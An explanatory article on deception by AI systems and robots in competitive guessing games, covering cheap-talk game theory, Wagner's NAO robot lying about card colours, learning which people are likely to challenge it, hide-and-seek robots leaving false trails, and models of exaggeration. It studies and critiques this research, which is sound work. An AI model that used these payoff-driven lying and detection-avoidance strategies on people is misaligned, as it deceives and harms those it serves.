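# Deception by AI systems in competitive guessing games

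## How a competitive guessing game works

In a competitive guessing game, one of two players knows a hidden fact, the other has to guess it, and the informed player gains when the guess is wrong. A simple example is a card game between a robot and a person. The robot looks at a playing card that the person cannot see and tells her a colour, red or black. She then guesses the card's colour. She scores if she is right; otherwise the robot scores. The robot does not have to tell the truth.

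Researchers have put robots, learning programs and language models in the informed player's role to find out when they make false statements. The card game resembles games that people play for fun, but it is simpler. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, point out that software agents for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and Werewolf, a party game with a hidden team of killers, face the same basic problem. One agent tries to gain an advantage by telling another agent something, without any commitment behind what it says. In those games a lie also involves alliances and many later moves, while the card game has only one statement, one guess and one score.

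### Players, messages and payoffs

Game theorists call the informed player the sender and the guessing player the receiver. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) gives the standard formal description, which has five parts: the possible states of the world (red card, black card), the receiver's possible actions (guess red, guess black), the probability of each state before anyone speaks (the prior, which is one half red for an ordinary deck), and a payoff function for each of the two players. A random draw fixes the state, and only the sender sees it. The sender chooses a message, the receiver receives it and chooses an action, and each player gets a payoff in points that depends on the state and the action.

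The sender's strategy gives the probability of sending each message in each state, and the receiver's strategy gives the probability of taking each action after each message. A pair of strategies forms an equilibrium if neither player could raise their own expected payoff by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays the same.

The message in the card game is cheap talk, meaning that it carries no penalty, binds nobody, and cannot be checked by the receiver before she guesses. Cheap talk is a kind of signalling game, in which a sender with private information sends any kind of message and a receiver then acts on it. *Issues in Communication Game* treats cheap talk as the special case in which neither player's payoff depends on the message. Other signalling games attach a penalty to the message. For example, the model in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and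 Zhu, 2018) penalises the sender by an amount that grows with the square of the distance between its report and the truth. A robot in the card game faces no such penalty for misreporting its card.

The philosopher David Lewis studied the version of the game in which the players' interests align in his 1969 book *Convention*. He wanted to explain how signals could come to have meaning. His simplest signalling game has two states, two signals and two acts, and both players gain when the act suits the state. Either pairing of signals with states works if both players keep to it, and Lewis called such a pairing a signalling system. Communication can still fail, because a sender that sends the same signal in every state and a receiver that ignores it also form an equilibrium. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, note that when there is no conflict of interest, telling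 the truth and believing it is an equilibrium, since neither player has any reason to do otherwise.

The competitive game uses the same cards, words and guesses but reverses the sender's payoffs. In the table, each player wins or loses 10 points a round. Naming the colour the sender stated counts as believing the sender, and naming the other colour counts as disbelieving it.

| Sender's statement | Receiver's response | Her guess | Competitive game (sender / receiver) | Common-interest game (sender / receiver) |
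|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Believes | Right | −10 / +10 | +10 / +10 |
| True | Disbelieves | Wrong | +10 / −10 | −10 / −10 |
| False | Believes | Wrong | +10 / −10 | −10 / −10 |
| False | Disbelieves | Right | −10 / +10 | +10 / +10 |

In the competitive column the two numbers always add up to zero, so the sender wins exactly what the receiver loses. Because there are only two colours, a receiver who disbelieves a false statement knows the true colour. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) analyses the same game with a coin toss, which also has two outcomes, instead of the die used in earlier experiments with people. A receiver who disbelieves a false report about a die still has five numbers to choose from and guesses the true one only one time in five.

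### What a lie is worth

If the receiver believes 80% of messages, whichever colour the sender states, a sender that always lies wins 10 points a round in 80% of rounds and loses 10 points a round in the rest. Its average score is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points a round, while a sender that always tells the truth averages −6. If the receiver believes half of the messages, both senders average zero.

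If the guesser believes a share b of the messages, lying earns the sender 20b − 10 points a round and telling the truth earns 10 − 20b. In Vieira and Fontanari's version, the stakes can be unequal: the sender wins v points for a wrong guess and loses w points for a right one. Lying then has an advantage of (v + w)(2b − 1) over telling the truth. The stakes change the size of this advantage, but its sign depends only on whether b is above or below one half. If the guesser believes 80% of messages and the stakes are 10 points either way, the advantage is 12 points a round, so a fine of more than 12 points for each false statement would make honesty the better policy. Such a fine is a lying cost, which is anything that makes a false statement less profitable.

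Distrust does not protect the receiver either. If she believes only 20% of the messages, the formulas swap places: the truthful sender earns 6 points a round and the liar loses 6. The payoffs reward wrong guesses, and against a very suspicious person the way to get one is to tell her the truth. (Whether a true statement made for that purpose counts as deception depends on the definition.)

A receiver is credulous if she believes messages more often than the sender's incentives justify. If the deck is even and the sender gains only from her mistakes, she is credulous when she believes more than half of the messages. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models such receivers, starting from the Allies' decision in 1944 to feint at Calais and attack Normandy. Some players in the model are fully rational, while others are boundedly rational, meaning that their reasoning about an opponent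 is limited. In some of the leading cases, the rational players exploit the limited ones with lies that carry no penalty, and are not fooled themselves.

A receiver who understands the payoff table would not keep believing 80% of the messages. If the sender always lies, she should always disbelieve it. But then the sender should switch to the truth, she should start believing it, and the sender should go back to lying. None of the four pairs of fixed habits is therefore stable. With an even deck, play is stable if the sender lies at random in half of the rounds and the receiver believes half of the messages, because neither of them gains by changing. Half of the lies still succeed, but so do half of the true statements, and the sender's average score is zero.

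### Why the message adds nothing when interests are fully opposed

In the fully opposed game, the receiver's accuracy in equilibrium (the share of rounds in which she guesses right) is the same as it would be with no message. A short proof shows this, so the zero in the last example does not depend on the deck being even.

Without messages, the guesser does best by always naming the more common colour, so her accuracy, m, equals that colour's prior probability. When she receives messages, she can still ignore them and name that colour every time, which gives her an accuracy of m whatever the sender does. In equilibrium she cannot do better by changing strategy, so her accuracy is at least m.

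The sender can say "red" every time, whatever the card. The guesser's guess then has no connection with the card, so no guessing rule can be right more often than m. In equilibrium the sender cannot gain by switching to this plan. Since the sender gains exactly when the guesser's accuracy falls, her equilibrium accuracy must already be m or lower. It is also at least m, so it equals m.

Kivinen and Kuzmics prove a lemma with the same two parts for cheap-talk games in general. The receiver can always get at least the payoff she would have without messages, and a sender that always sends the same message can keep her from getting more. In most games the sender doesn't want to do this because it would lose too, but it does when the players' interests are fully opposed. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, every equilibrium of the zero-sum game gives the players the same payoffs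 as a babbling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

Babichenko and colleagues observe that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender reveals nothing, even when the players want the same thing. If the receiver ignores the messages, the sender has no reason to match them to the card, and if the messages don't match the card, the receiver has no reason to pay attention to them. Players who want the same thing can also reach a better equilibrium than babbling, but full opponents cannot.

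Suppose the deck is 70% red. With no message, the receiver names red every time, is right in 70% of rounds and earns an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points a round, while the sender loses 4. The sender can't reduce that loss by telling the truth in a random 60% of rounds if the receiver knows it is doing so. In 100 rounds with 70 red cards, the sender calls 42 of the red cards "red" and 28 "black". Of the 30 black cards, it calls 18 "black" and 12 "red". The receiver therefore hears "red" 54 times, and the card is red in 42 of those rounds. She hears "black" 46 times, and the card is red in 28 of those. Red is the better guess after either word, so she still names red every time and is right in 70 rounds.

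The messages in this example carry a little information, since they move her estimate that the card is red up to 78% or down to 61%, but never enough to change her guess. This is why the claim in the lecture notes is that payoffs match those under babbling, not that every message is empty.

If the sender tells the truth in 90% of rounds, the receiver should guess the colour it names, and her accuracy rises to 90%. If it tells the truth in only 10% of rounds, she should guess the opposite colour, and her accuracy is again 90%. In general, if the sender tells the truth in a share t of rounds whatever the colour, her best accuracy is the largest of 0.7, t and 1 − t, so any truth rate between 30% and 70% limits her to 70%. The best a hostile sender can do against a receiver who responds well is to give her no useful information. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and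 Belardinelli, 2022) reports the same finding from earlier work on zero-sum deception games, where the deceiver's best strategy distorts the signal so completely that the target learns nothing from it.

A credulous receiver does much worse with this deck. If she believes 80% of the messages and the sender always lies, she is right in only 20% of rounds and loses an average of 6 points per round. She would have earned 4 points per round if she had ignored the messages, so believing them leaves her 10 points per round worse off.

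According to the MIT notes, the result can fail if the two players merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders and the strengths of their preferences do not mirror each other. This problem does not arise with two possible guesses, but it can with three or more. Suppose there are two guesses, and a wrong one earns the sender 50 points when the card is red and 10 when it is black. If one message made the guesser name red less often than another did, the sender would send it every time the card was red and never when it was black. The guesser would soon learn that the message means red and name red whenever she heard it, which contradicts the assumption that it made her name red less often. So the messages cannot change her guesses, and she is back at m.

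### When lying can pay

A lie therefore benefits the sender over many rounds only if the receiver is credulous, the players' interests partly agree, or the receiver has to act without being able to check the statement.

Credulity is the simplest of these openings, but it tends not to last. A receiver who sees each card after her guess can count how often the robot lied. If she believed the robot 80% of the time and it always lied, she would lose four rounds in five. Her credulity lasts longer when the cards stay face down and she never learns her score, or when she plays only once.

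If the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree, the receiver does better on average by listening to the sender than by ignoring it. Because she has reason to listen, the sender can sometimes steer her away from the choice that is best for her. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that costless messages are never credible and the view that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes. How much a message can convey depends on how far the interests overlap.

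Whether reputation can keep a sender honest also depends on whether its interests overlap with the receiver's. Kivinen and Kuzmics discuss the strategy behind the proverb "fool me once, shame on you", in which the receiver believes the sender until she catches it in a lie and ignores it from then on. The threat works only if the sender dislikes being ignored. In the fully opposed game with an even deck, a truthful sender that the receiver always believes loses 10 points a round, while one that she ignores loses nothing on average. The sender is therefore better off being ignored, so repeating the game does not keep it honest.

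The third opening for deception arises when the target can hardly check what she is told. Ward and colleagues prove that nobody can deceive an agent about a variable it observes, and Zhang and Zhu make a similar point informally: deception works on information that the target gets indirectly and can hardly verify. In all cheap talk, the target is in this position until she guesses. In some games, she stays in it afterwards. In the game in Wagner's *Lies and Deception* (2016), the person guesses first, and the robot then announces whether she was right, without ever having to show her the card. The points depend on whether she believes she guessed correctly, so the robot gains whenever she accepts a false "wrong". The proof above relied on her freedom to ignore the message and guess for herself, but here she has already guessed, and the announcement is her only information about the result.

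### Why the design isolates lying, and what counts as a lie

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to show that a machine lied, because someone has to establish what was true, what information the machine had, and what it stood to gain from saying something else. In a guessing game, all of this is settled in advance. The experimenter knows the card and that the sender has seen it, because the robot's camera reading or the text given to a language model is on record. The experimenter can then change only the payoffs. Wagner's cooperative and competitive games use the same robot and the same cards, with 10 points at stake either way, and differ only in who gains when the person believes she guessed right. If false statements become more common or appear in different rounds, the payoffs are the natural explanation.

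The theory also provides a standard for judging a model's behaviour. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) makes a language model the sender in a single round of cheap talk, with no training inside the game, and compares its behaviour with the equilibrium prediction. Unlike a count of false statements, this comparison can show that a model is more candid than self-interest would make it. But it assumes that the model is trying to maximise its points. A robot can be programmed to do that, whereas a language model is only told that it will score, and may not act as though the points matter to it.

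Wagner defines a lie as a false statement by someone who knows that it is false. In a minimal sense, a machine can be said to know this when its statement contradicts its own record of the card. If a robot's camera mistakes a red card for a black one in poor light and the robot then says "black", the statement is an error rather than a lie. Such errors should occur at about the same rate whatever the payoffs are. If a sender misreports 3 cards in 100 when interests agree and 60 in 100 when they conflict, camera errors can account for roughly 3 of the 60. A robot that misreads a red card as black and tries to lie about it will say "red" and accidentally tell the truth. To catch such cases, the experimenter needs a record of what the sender perceived as well as of the card itself.

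The definition also presupposes that the words have a fixed meaning. In Lewis's game, a sender that always says "black" for red cards communicates perfectly with a receiver who has learned to reverse the message. Kivinen and Kuzmics remark that such a consistent swap could be seen as truthfulness in a different vocabulary. Zhang and Zhu address this problem by including in their model a rule, known to both players, that defines what each message reports. In experiments with cards, the ordinary meanings of English words serve as this rule.

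A sender that stays silent has made no statement, so it has not lied, but its silence may still inform the receiver. If the robot speaks up for red cards and stays quiet for black ones, its silence means black. The formal model treats silence as one more message, so the proof about opposed interests covers it. A hostile sender that can stay silent still cannot push an alert receiver below her no-message accuracy. Ward and colleagues count lies of omission as deception, though they are not lies on Wagner's definition. A game that makes the sender name a colour in every round avoids the question of how to classify silence, because each round then produces a statement that is either true or false.

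## A robot that lies about the colour of a card

Wagner, then a roboticist at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, played the card game with a real robot, a humanoid NAO with cameras, speech recognition and a synthetic voice. He published the results in 2014 in the collection *Robots that Talk and Listen*. He knew of no earlier robot that had told a spoken lie. In each round, the NAO looked at a card, listened for the person's guess, and then announced the card's colour.

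The guesser never sees the card, and the points depend on what she believes about the guess she has already made. Wagner compares her to a student who can't read a professor's recommendation letter and has to decide whether to use it based only on what he knows about the professor.

### Payoffs and dispositions

The robot uses an outcome matrix to decide what to announce. This table gives each party's reward minus cost for every combination of their actions. Wagner takes his version from interdependence theory, Harold Kelley and John Thibaut's 1978 psychological account of how two people's choices affect each other.

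Interdependence theory adds a step to standard game theory. People first transform the rewards in front of them to reflect their feelings and character, and then act on the transformed rewards. Wagner calls a stable preference for one such transformation a disposition. An egoistic robot leaves its own rewards unchanged, while an altruistic robot replaces them with its partner's, so it picks whatever is best for the partner.

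The card game has a cooperative and a competitive version:

| Person's guess | Robot's announcement | What she then believes | Cooperative game (robot / person) | Competitive game (robot / person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | She was right | +10 / +10 | −10 / +10 |
| Right | False | She was wrong | −10 / −10 | +10 / −10 |
| Wrong | True | She was wrong | −10 / −10 | +10 / −10 |
| Wrong | False | She was right | +10 / +10 | −10 / +10 |

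Suppose the game is competitive and she has guessed right. The truth would give the robot −10 and her +10, and a lie would reverse these payoffs. The egoistic robot considers only its own payoff, so it lies, while the altruistic robot considers only hers, so it tells the truth. If she has guessed wrong, the egoist tells the truth and the altruist lies to spare her the loss. Wagner calls the egoist's lie deceptive, because it benefits the liar at her expense, and the altruist's lie prosocial, because it benefits her at the liar's expense.

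In the cooperative game, both robots aim to make her believe she was right, so both lie only when she was wrong. Wagner concludes from this that an observer cannot work out a liar's disposition from a cooperative situation. A robot trying to find out why a patient keeps making excuses to avoid therapy might have to be more confrontational with the patient.

He states the cooperative prediction for a robot of any disposition, which is too broad. One of the eight dispositions he lists is malevolence, which means choosing whatever is worst for the partner. A malevolent robot in the cooperative game would tell a person who had guessed right that she was wrong, even though it would lose 10 points itself. A "fair" robot, which tries to keep the two scores as close as possible, would have no preference, because the scores in that game are always equal. The prediction does hold for the two dispositions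 he tested.

### Four conditions of twenty rounds

Wagner ran 20 rounds for each combination of game and disposition, and a coin flip decided the person's guess in every round. These are the results as he printed them:

| | Cooperative, altruistic | Cooperative, egoistic | Competitive, altruistic | Competitive, egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies when the guess was right | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
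| Lies when the guess was wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Lies overall | 60% | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| Person's average points | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Robot's average points | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The lie rates match the predictions exactly, but the points for the altruistic robot in the competitive game do not match the payoffs. That robot told the truth after every right guess and lied after every wrong one, so it always told the person she was right. She should therefore have averaged +10 and the robot −10 under the payoff table. The printed figures are reversed and identical to those in the next column, so the most likely explanation is a copying error. Such an error would not affect the lie rates, which show what the robot did.

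The overall lie rates provide little information about the robot. In the cooperative game, the egoistic robot lied in 70% of rounds and the altruistic one in 60%, but both followed the same rule. The rates differed because the coin produced 14 wrong guesses out of 20 in the egoistic condition and 12 in the altruistic one.

A more serious weakness is that the robot's announcements never vary within a condition. The egoistic robot in the competitive game lies whenever the guess is right and tells the truth whenever it is wrong, so it announces a wrong guess in all 20 rounds. In the other three conditions, the robot announces a right guess every time. These announcements carry no information about the card, just like the messages in a babbling equilibrium. A person guessing at random would be wrong five times in a row only once in 32 attempts, and ten times in a row only once in 1,024, so anyone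 trying to win would soon stop believing the robot.

The scoring does not account for such doubts, because it assumes that the person accepts every announcement. A coin made the guesses, so there was no belief to measure. If a person came to disbelieve more than half of the announcements, a robot that kept telling her she was wrong would lose points on average.

### When the person can challenge the robot

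In a second experiment, Wagner let the person challenge the announcement, which introduced a penalty for lying. The robot now had to learn how likely each person was to challenge it.

The people wore either an orange prisoner's uniform or a green doctor's uniform. Those in orange challenged with a probability of 0.8 and those in green with a probability of 0.2. The link between colour and behaviour was arbitrary, and the robot started with no information about it. It played 24 rounds, six with each of four people. Each person was told the card's colour beforehand and always guessed right, so that the robot always had a reason to lie. The challenges followed a random schedule fixed in advance.

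The robot learned in two ways. While playing with one person, it adjusted its estimate of how often she would challenge, which Wagner calls partner modelling. After each person's six rounds, it grouped its model of her with similar models of earlier partners and learned which shirt colour went with which group, forming what Wagner calls stereotypes. When it met a stranger in orange, it could start from what it had learned about the last person in orange.

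He compared this robot with two simpler ones. One modelled each person but started from scratch with each new one. The other learned nothing and assumed that everyone would challenge half of the time.

| Robot | Lies to people in orange (0.8) | Lies to people in green (0.2) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner models and stereotypes | 25% | 92% | −160 |
| Partner models only | 50% | 92% | −220 |
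| Fixed assumption of 0.5 | 100% | 100% | −240 |

All three totals are negative because the person always guessed right, so the robot lost points in every honest round. The robot that used stereotypes lied least to the people likely to catch it, and it lost the fewest points.

How often a person can challenge before lying stops benefiting the robot depends on how one interprets the points. An unchallenged lie earns the robot 10 points, and Wagner describes a punishment of 20 points for a lie that the person challenges. If the person challenges with probability p, a lie earns on average 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, points.

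The value of telling the truth is less clear. The robot loses 10 points if it tells the truth and the person doesn't challenge it. Wagner says that the robot earns 30 points in total when a person challenges it wrongly, but he describes this rule for a person who has guessed the card wrongly, which never happened in this experiment. If the 30 points apply anyway, telling the truth earns −10(1 − p) + 30p, or 40p − 10. Lying is then better when 10 − 30p is greater than 40p − 10, that is, when p is below 2/7, about 29%. If the robot instead loses 10 points for telling the truth whether or not the person challenges it, lying is better when 10 − 30p is greater than −10, that is, when p is below 2/3.

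Whether the limit is 2/7 or 2/3, a robot that knows the probabilities should lie to people in green and tell the truth to people in orange. A robot that assumes a probability of 0.5 should tell the truth if the limit is 2/7 and lie if it is 2/3. Wagner's fixed-assumption robot lied in every round, so the limit cannot be 2/7 if the robot was maximising its points.

The printed totals suggest a third reading, in which each uniform accounted for 12 rounds and the percentages correspond to 3, 6, 11 and 12 lies out of 12. The totals then work out if the robot loses 30 points for a caught lie (the 20-point punishment plus a further 10) and always loses 10 for telling the truth. The fixed-assumption robot would have told 24 lies. The schedule should produce about 12 challenges in 24 rounds, and exactly 12 would give the printed score of 12 × 10 − 12 × 30 = −240. The robot with partner models told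 17 lies, and its −220 fits if the person caught 8 of them. The robot with stereotypes told 14, and its −160 fits if she caught 5.

With those payoffs, a lie earns 10 − 40p on average, and the break-even probability is one half. The fixed-assumption robot therefore expected the same score from a lie as from the truth, and it may have lied every time only because of how the program broke ties. A robot that told the truth in all 24 rounds would also have scored −240. Under this schedule, the robot could gain only by choosing whom to lie to.

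The differences are small. The robot with stereotypes told three fewer lies than the one with partner models alone, and all three would have been caught. In each of those rounds it lost 10 points instead of 30, which accounts for the whole gap of 60 points. This is what one would expect if the robot needed a few rounds to learn about the first person in orange and then applied the lesson to the second. But three rounds are weak evidence for how much stereotypes help in general.

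### What the card game tests

Nobody in either experiment was really trying to beat the robot. In one, a coin flip determined each guess, and in the other, a person who already knew the card challenged the robot on a schedule. She could not grow suspicious or change her approach after catching the robot in a lie, so the results don't show how a real player would react to being deceived.

Wagner gave the robot the payoffs and a disposition, and its program chose the statement with the highest value. Once the camera has read the card and the microphone has picked up the guess, lie rates of 0% and 100% follow from the payoff table. The first experiment therefore tests whether the theory can run on a physical robot that has to see cards and understand speech. It does not estimate how often a robot would lie if nobody had set up the incentive. The challenge version comes closer to learned behaviour,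 since the robot had to find out who was likely to challenge it, but it learned only when a lie would be punished.

Wagner responds to the charge that he simply built a lying robot by saying that the robot had no explicit model of lying and did not understand what a lie is. Nobody wrote a rule that made it lie after a right guess. It compared the consequences of two statements, one of which happened to be false. He concludes that a machine can lie without having a concept of lying.

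That conclusion holds up, and it matters for machines more capable than a NAO, because removing every mention of lying from a program would not remove the behaviour. But the conclusion is limited, because the designer included the false statement among the robot's options and scored them without giving truth any value of its own. Many people dislike lying even when it benefits them. A robot with a similar aversion would need a penalty for lying in its payoff table. Without that penalty, it chooses between saying "red" and "black" only by comparing their payoffs.

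Wagner asks how a robot would discover that it can lie. His best guess is that it would watch someone else lie and then add false statements to its own model of the game. He calls the experiments proofs of concept in somewhat contrived situations, and names exaggeration, where the speaker also chooses the size of the lie, as a next step.

### The earlier hide-and-seek robots

The framework behind the card game came from work on deception without words. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin imagined a valuable robot at a military base that is about to be overrun. The robot has to hide, and it can leave a false trail to mislead the enemy. They adopted a definition from biology, that deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, and used it to derive two conditions that a situation must meet before a robot should deceive.

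The parties must be in conflict, because if they wanted the same outcome, a true message would serve both. The deceiver must also stand to benefit, which requires that its outcome depend on what the other party does. The competitive card game meets both conditions. The cooperative game involves no conflict, and the robot would not benefit from lying in a version where it earned the same whatever the person believed.

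Wagner and Arkin turned the conditions into a program that scores an outcome matrix for dependence and for agreement between the parties, and recommends deception when dependence is high enough and agreement is low enough. It recommends deception in a purely competitive situation and in the prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by betraying the other, but not in a cooperative situation. The designer chooses the cut-offs, and that choice can change the recommendation. The purely competitive example scored 0.5 for dependence against a cut-off of 0.49, so the program would not have recommended deception there if the cut-off had been slightly higher, at 0.51.

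They also ran the program on 1,000 matrices filled with random numbers, of which 191 met both conditions. A simulated deceiver that acted on the recommendation earned significantly more on average than one that never deceived, even when only 80% of its deceptions worked. The simulation assumed that in those 191 cases the deceiver could replace the matrix its opponent believed in.

To choose a particular deception, the hider first writes down the true matrix, in which the seeker gains 10 points by searching the right corridor and loses 10 by searching a wrong one. It then constructs the matrix it wants the seeker to believe, lowering the value of searching the real hiding place and raising the value of searching elsewhere. Finally, it predicts how each of its possible false signals would change the seeker's beliefs and picks the one that would bring them closest to the desired matrix. To make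 these predictions, the hider must know something about the seeker, since a false heat signature would not affect a robot without an infrared sensor.

A simulation with three corridors tested how much this knowledge matters. The seeker had some combination of infrared, hearing and vision, or no sensors at all. The hider could ask up to three questions about these sensors, and the seeker answered honestly. The hider escaped in 78% of cases when it asked nothing and in 95% when it asked all three questions. A seeker that searched at random would miss it about 67% of the time. Even a hider that always fooled the seekers with sensors would escape in only about 96% of cases, because one of the eight types of seeker has no sensors and can only guess.

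Wagner and Arkin then used two small wheeled robots, a hider and a seeker. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and the hider drove to each place ten times to learn which markers it usually knocked over on the way. The seeker did the same separately. In the trials, the hider drove towards one hiding place, knocked over the markers for that route, and then went to another. The seeker searched the hiding place that the fallen markers made most likely.

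The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials, or 75%. This alone is weak evidence, because a seeker that ignored the markers and searched at random would have about a 30% chance of missing the hider at least 15 times. But in the 13 trials where the hider left the trail it had planned, the seeker went to the wrong place every time. A random search would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of doing that, so the false trail was clearly guiding the seeker. All five failures were among the other seven trials, in which the hider drove clumsily and knocked over the wrong markers. Wagner described the results as imperfect and preliminary in Georgia Tech's September 2010 press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*.

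The seeker was also easy to deceive, because it never considered that the trail might be false. Wagner and Arkin deliberately limited each encounter to a single round, with no learning from earlier ones, and left it to others to study a seeker that models the hider. A seeker that expected a false trail could rule out the place the markers pointed to and search one of the other two, finding the hider half of the time. The hider would then do better to leave a true trail sometimes. In equilibrium, the markers would help the seeker no more than messages help the guesser in the fully opposed card game, and the seeker would find the hider in one trial out of three.

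## Exaggerating a colour instead of stating a false one

A robot that can only say "red" or "black" cannot tell a small lie. If the card shows a shade between white and deep red, the robot can name a shade slightly or much deeper than the real one. In the chapter that describes the card game, Wagner treats an exaggeration as a statement whose main aspects are true to some degree. A robot that calls a pink card crimson is right that the card is a kind of red but wrong about how red it is. By his definition, it is still lying because it knows that the card isn't crimson.

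Like the lies in the card game, exaggerations can be deceptive or prosocial. A robot that exaggerates how red a card is to win points from the guesser deceives her. A therapy robot that exaggerates a patient's progress to keep her exercising may be telling a prosocial lie, if she is the one who benefits.

Wagner modelled exaggeration in *The Most Intelligent Robots Are Those that Exaggerate* (2015), part of the AAAI symposium collection *Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines*. According to the paper's abstract, the robot exaggerates somewhat in most early interactions and less in later ones, because the penalty for lying rises linearly with the number of lies.

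The title links exaggeration to intelligence, with some justification. In the yes-or-no card game, the robot only has to work out which of two answers benefits it more. To choose how much to exaggerate, it must also estimate how much the receiver will believe. A bigger lie benefits the robot more if she believes it, but she is less likely to do so.

### How large a lie pays best

A simple model, which is not Wagner's own, illustrates this trade-off. The shades run from 0 (white) to 100 (deep red), and the robot gains when the receiver guesses too high. The robot names a shade d steps above the true one. If the receiver accepts the claim, the robot gains r points per step, or r·d in total, and if she rejects it, the robot gains nothing. She accepts it with probability 1 − d/D, where D is the smallest exaggeration she always rejects.

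With r = 1 and D = 100, she accepts an exaggeration of 10 steps 90% of the time, so it earns 9 points on average. She accepts an exaggeration of 90 steps only 10% of the time, so it also earns 9 points on average. The best choice is an exaggeration of 50 steps, halfway between no exaggeration and one she always rejects. It earns 25 points on average, even though she rejects it half the time.

The robot also pays for its record. Wagner and Arkin (2009) gave a reason to expect this when they warned that people may judge a robot that deceives too often to be unreliable or maleficent. Let the penalty for a lie be c·n·d, where n is the number of lies the robot has already told. The first lie is then free, and each later lie costs more per step than the one before. The robot's expected payoff from a departure of d is

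r·d·(1 − d/D) − c·n·d.

One more step of exaggeration changes this payoff by about r − 2rd/D − cn. The robot should keep adding steps until that amount falls to zero, which happens at

d = (D/2)(1 − cn/r).

With c = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the best departure is 50 for the first lie, 45 for the second and 40 for the third. It falls to 25 after five lies and to zero after ten. The receiver accepts half of the 50-step claims but three quarters of the 25-step claims, so the robot's later, smaller lies are more likely to succeed. Even so, the expected payoff falls from 25 points for the first lie to 6.25 for the sixth.

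The formula maximises the payoff of one round at a time, but a robot that planned ahead would make the same choices if every round offered the same stakes. The penalty depends on how many lies the robot has told, not how large they were, so telling a smaller lie in one round doesn't reduce the penalty for later ones. Skipping a lie doesn't help either, because the next lie carries the same penalty whenever the robot tells it.

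Planning does matter if the stakes vary. Suppose the robot has told nine lies and the next round will be worth 2 points a step instead of 1. Its best lie now, a departure of 5 steps, would earn 0.25 points but reduce the expected payoff of the next lie from about 15.1 points to 12.5. A robot that plans ahead would tell the truth now and save its lie for the more valuable round. An observer who saw only the current round might think the robot was being honest.

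### How the form of the penalty changes the lies

The penalty c·n·d is smaller for smaller lies. Suppose instead that each lie carries a penalty of k·n, whatever its size. The penalty then affects whether lying is worthwhile, but not which lie is best. With k = 5, the best lie earns an average of 25 − 5n points, so the robot keeps exaggerating by 50 steps until it has told five lies. On average, a sixth would earn nothing and a seventh would lose 5 points, so it switches to the truth.

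A penalty can also grow with the square of the departure, as in the Zhang and Zhu model. If the penalty is 0.01·n·d², the best departure is 50/(1 + n), which falls quickly at first as n grows but never reaches zero. The square of a very small number is even smaller, so the penalty for a slight enough exaggeration is always less than the gain.

| Lies already told | Best departure if the penalty is 0.1·n·d | Best departure if the penalty is 5·n | Best departure if the penalty is 0.01·n·d² |
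|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

All three penalties rise linearly with the number of earlier lies. In the paper's abstract, Wagner attributes the decline in exaggeration to this kind of rise, but the rise alone doesn't determine how exaggeration declines. A robot's lies may shrink gradually to nothing, stop all at once, or shrink without ever stopping, depending on how the penalty accounts for the size of each lie.

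An average over many games could hide the difference. If four robots face the flat penalty with k equal to 25, 12.5, 5 and 2.5, they stop lying after one, two, five and ten lies respectively. Their average exaggeration is 50 steps in the first round, 37.5 in the second, 25 in the next three and 12.5 in the five after that. The average declines gradually even though every lie was 50 steps. To find out whether a robot's lies shrink, an experimenter has to look at the sequence from each game.

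Smaller lies can add up to more deception overall. Under the proportional penalty, the robot tells ten lies, and the receiver's guesses are too high by a total of about 179 steps on average. Under the flat penalty, it tells five larger lies and misleads her by a total of 125 steps. Different values of c and k could reverse this result, but a designer who wants to limit the harm to the receiver should still not judge a penalty only by whether it makes the lies smaller.

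### A receiver who learns

The acceptance rule in this model is open to challenge because it makes the receiver's doubts depend on the gap between the claim and the truth, which she doesn't know. The rule makes sense if she has glimpsed the card in poor light, because a large exaggeration would then look more wrong to her than a small one.

If she has seen nothing, she can judge only the claim itself. She may think deep reds are rare, for example, and accept a claimed shade x with probability 1 − x/100. With no penalty, the best exaggeration is then half the distance between the true shade and 100. That is 45 steps for a pale card at 10 but only 10 steps for a strong red at 80. Under this rule, she would also reject an honest robot's report of a shade of 80 four times out of five.

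The more serious weakness is that she never learns. She accepts half of 50-step exaggerations in the first round and would still accept half in the hundredth, even if she had seen every card after guessing.

She could learn by becoming more suspicious. Suppose the robot faces no penalty, but each exposed lie lowers D, the departure at which she stops believing the robot, by 10 steps. The robot's best departure is always half of D, so it falls from 50 to 45 and then 40, just as it did under the proportional penalty. Because the lies are the same under both explanations, a researcher would need her responses to tell which is right. If she were becoming more suspicious, she would keep accepting half of the claims, whereas under the penalty she would accept a larger share as the lies got smaller.

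She could also correct the claims instead of accepting or rejecting them whole. If she knows the robot benefits when she guesses high, she can subtract the amount by which it usually exaggerates. Suppose the robot gains a point for each step her corrected guess is too high, loses a point for each step it is too low, and loses 0.01·d² points whenever it exaggerates by d steps, regardless of its record. It then scores highest by exaggerating by 50 steps, whatever amount she subtracts.

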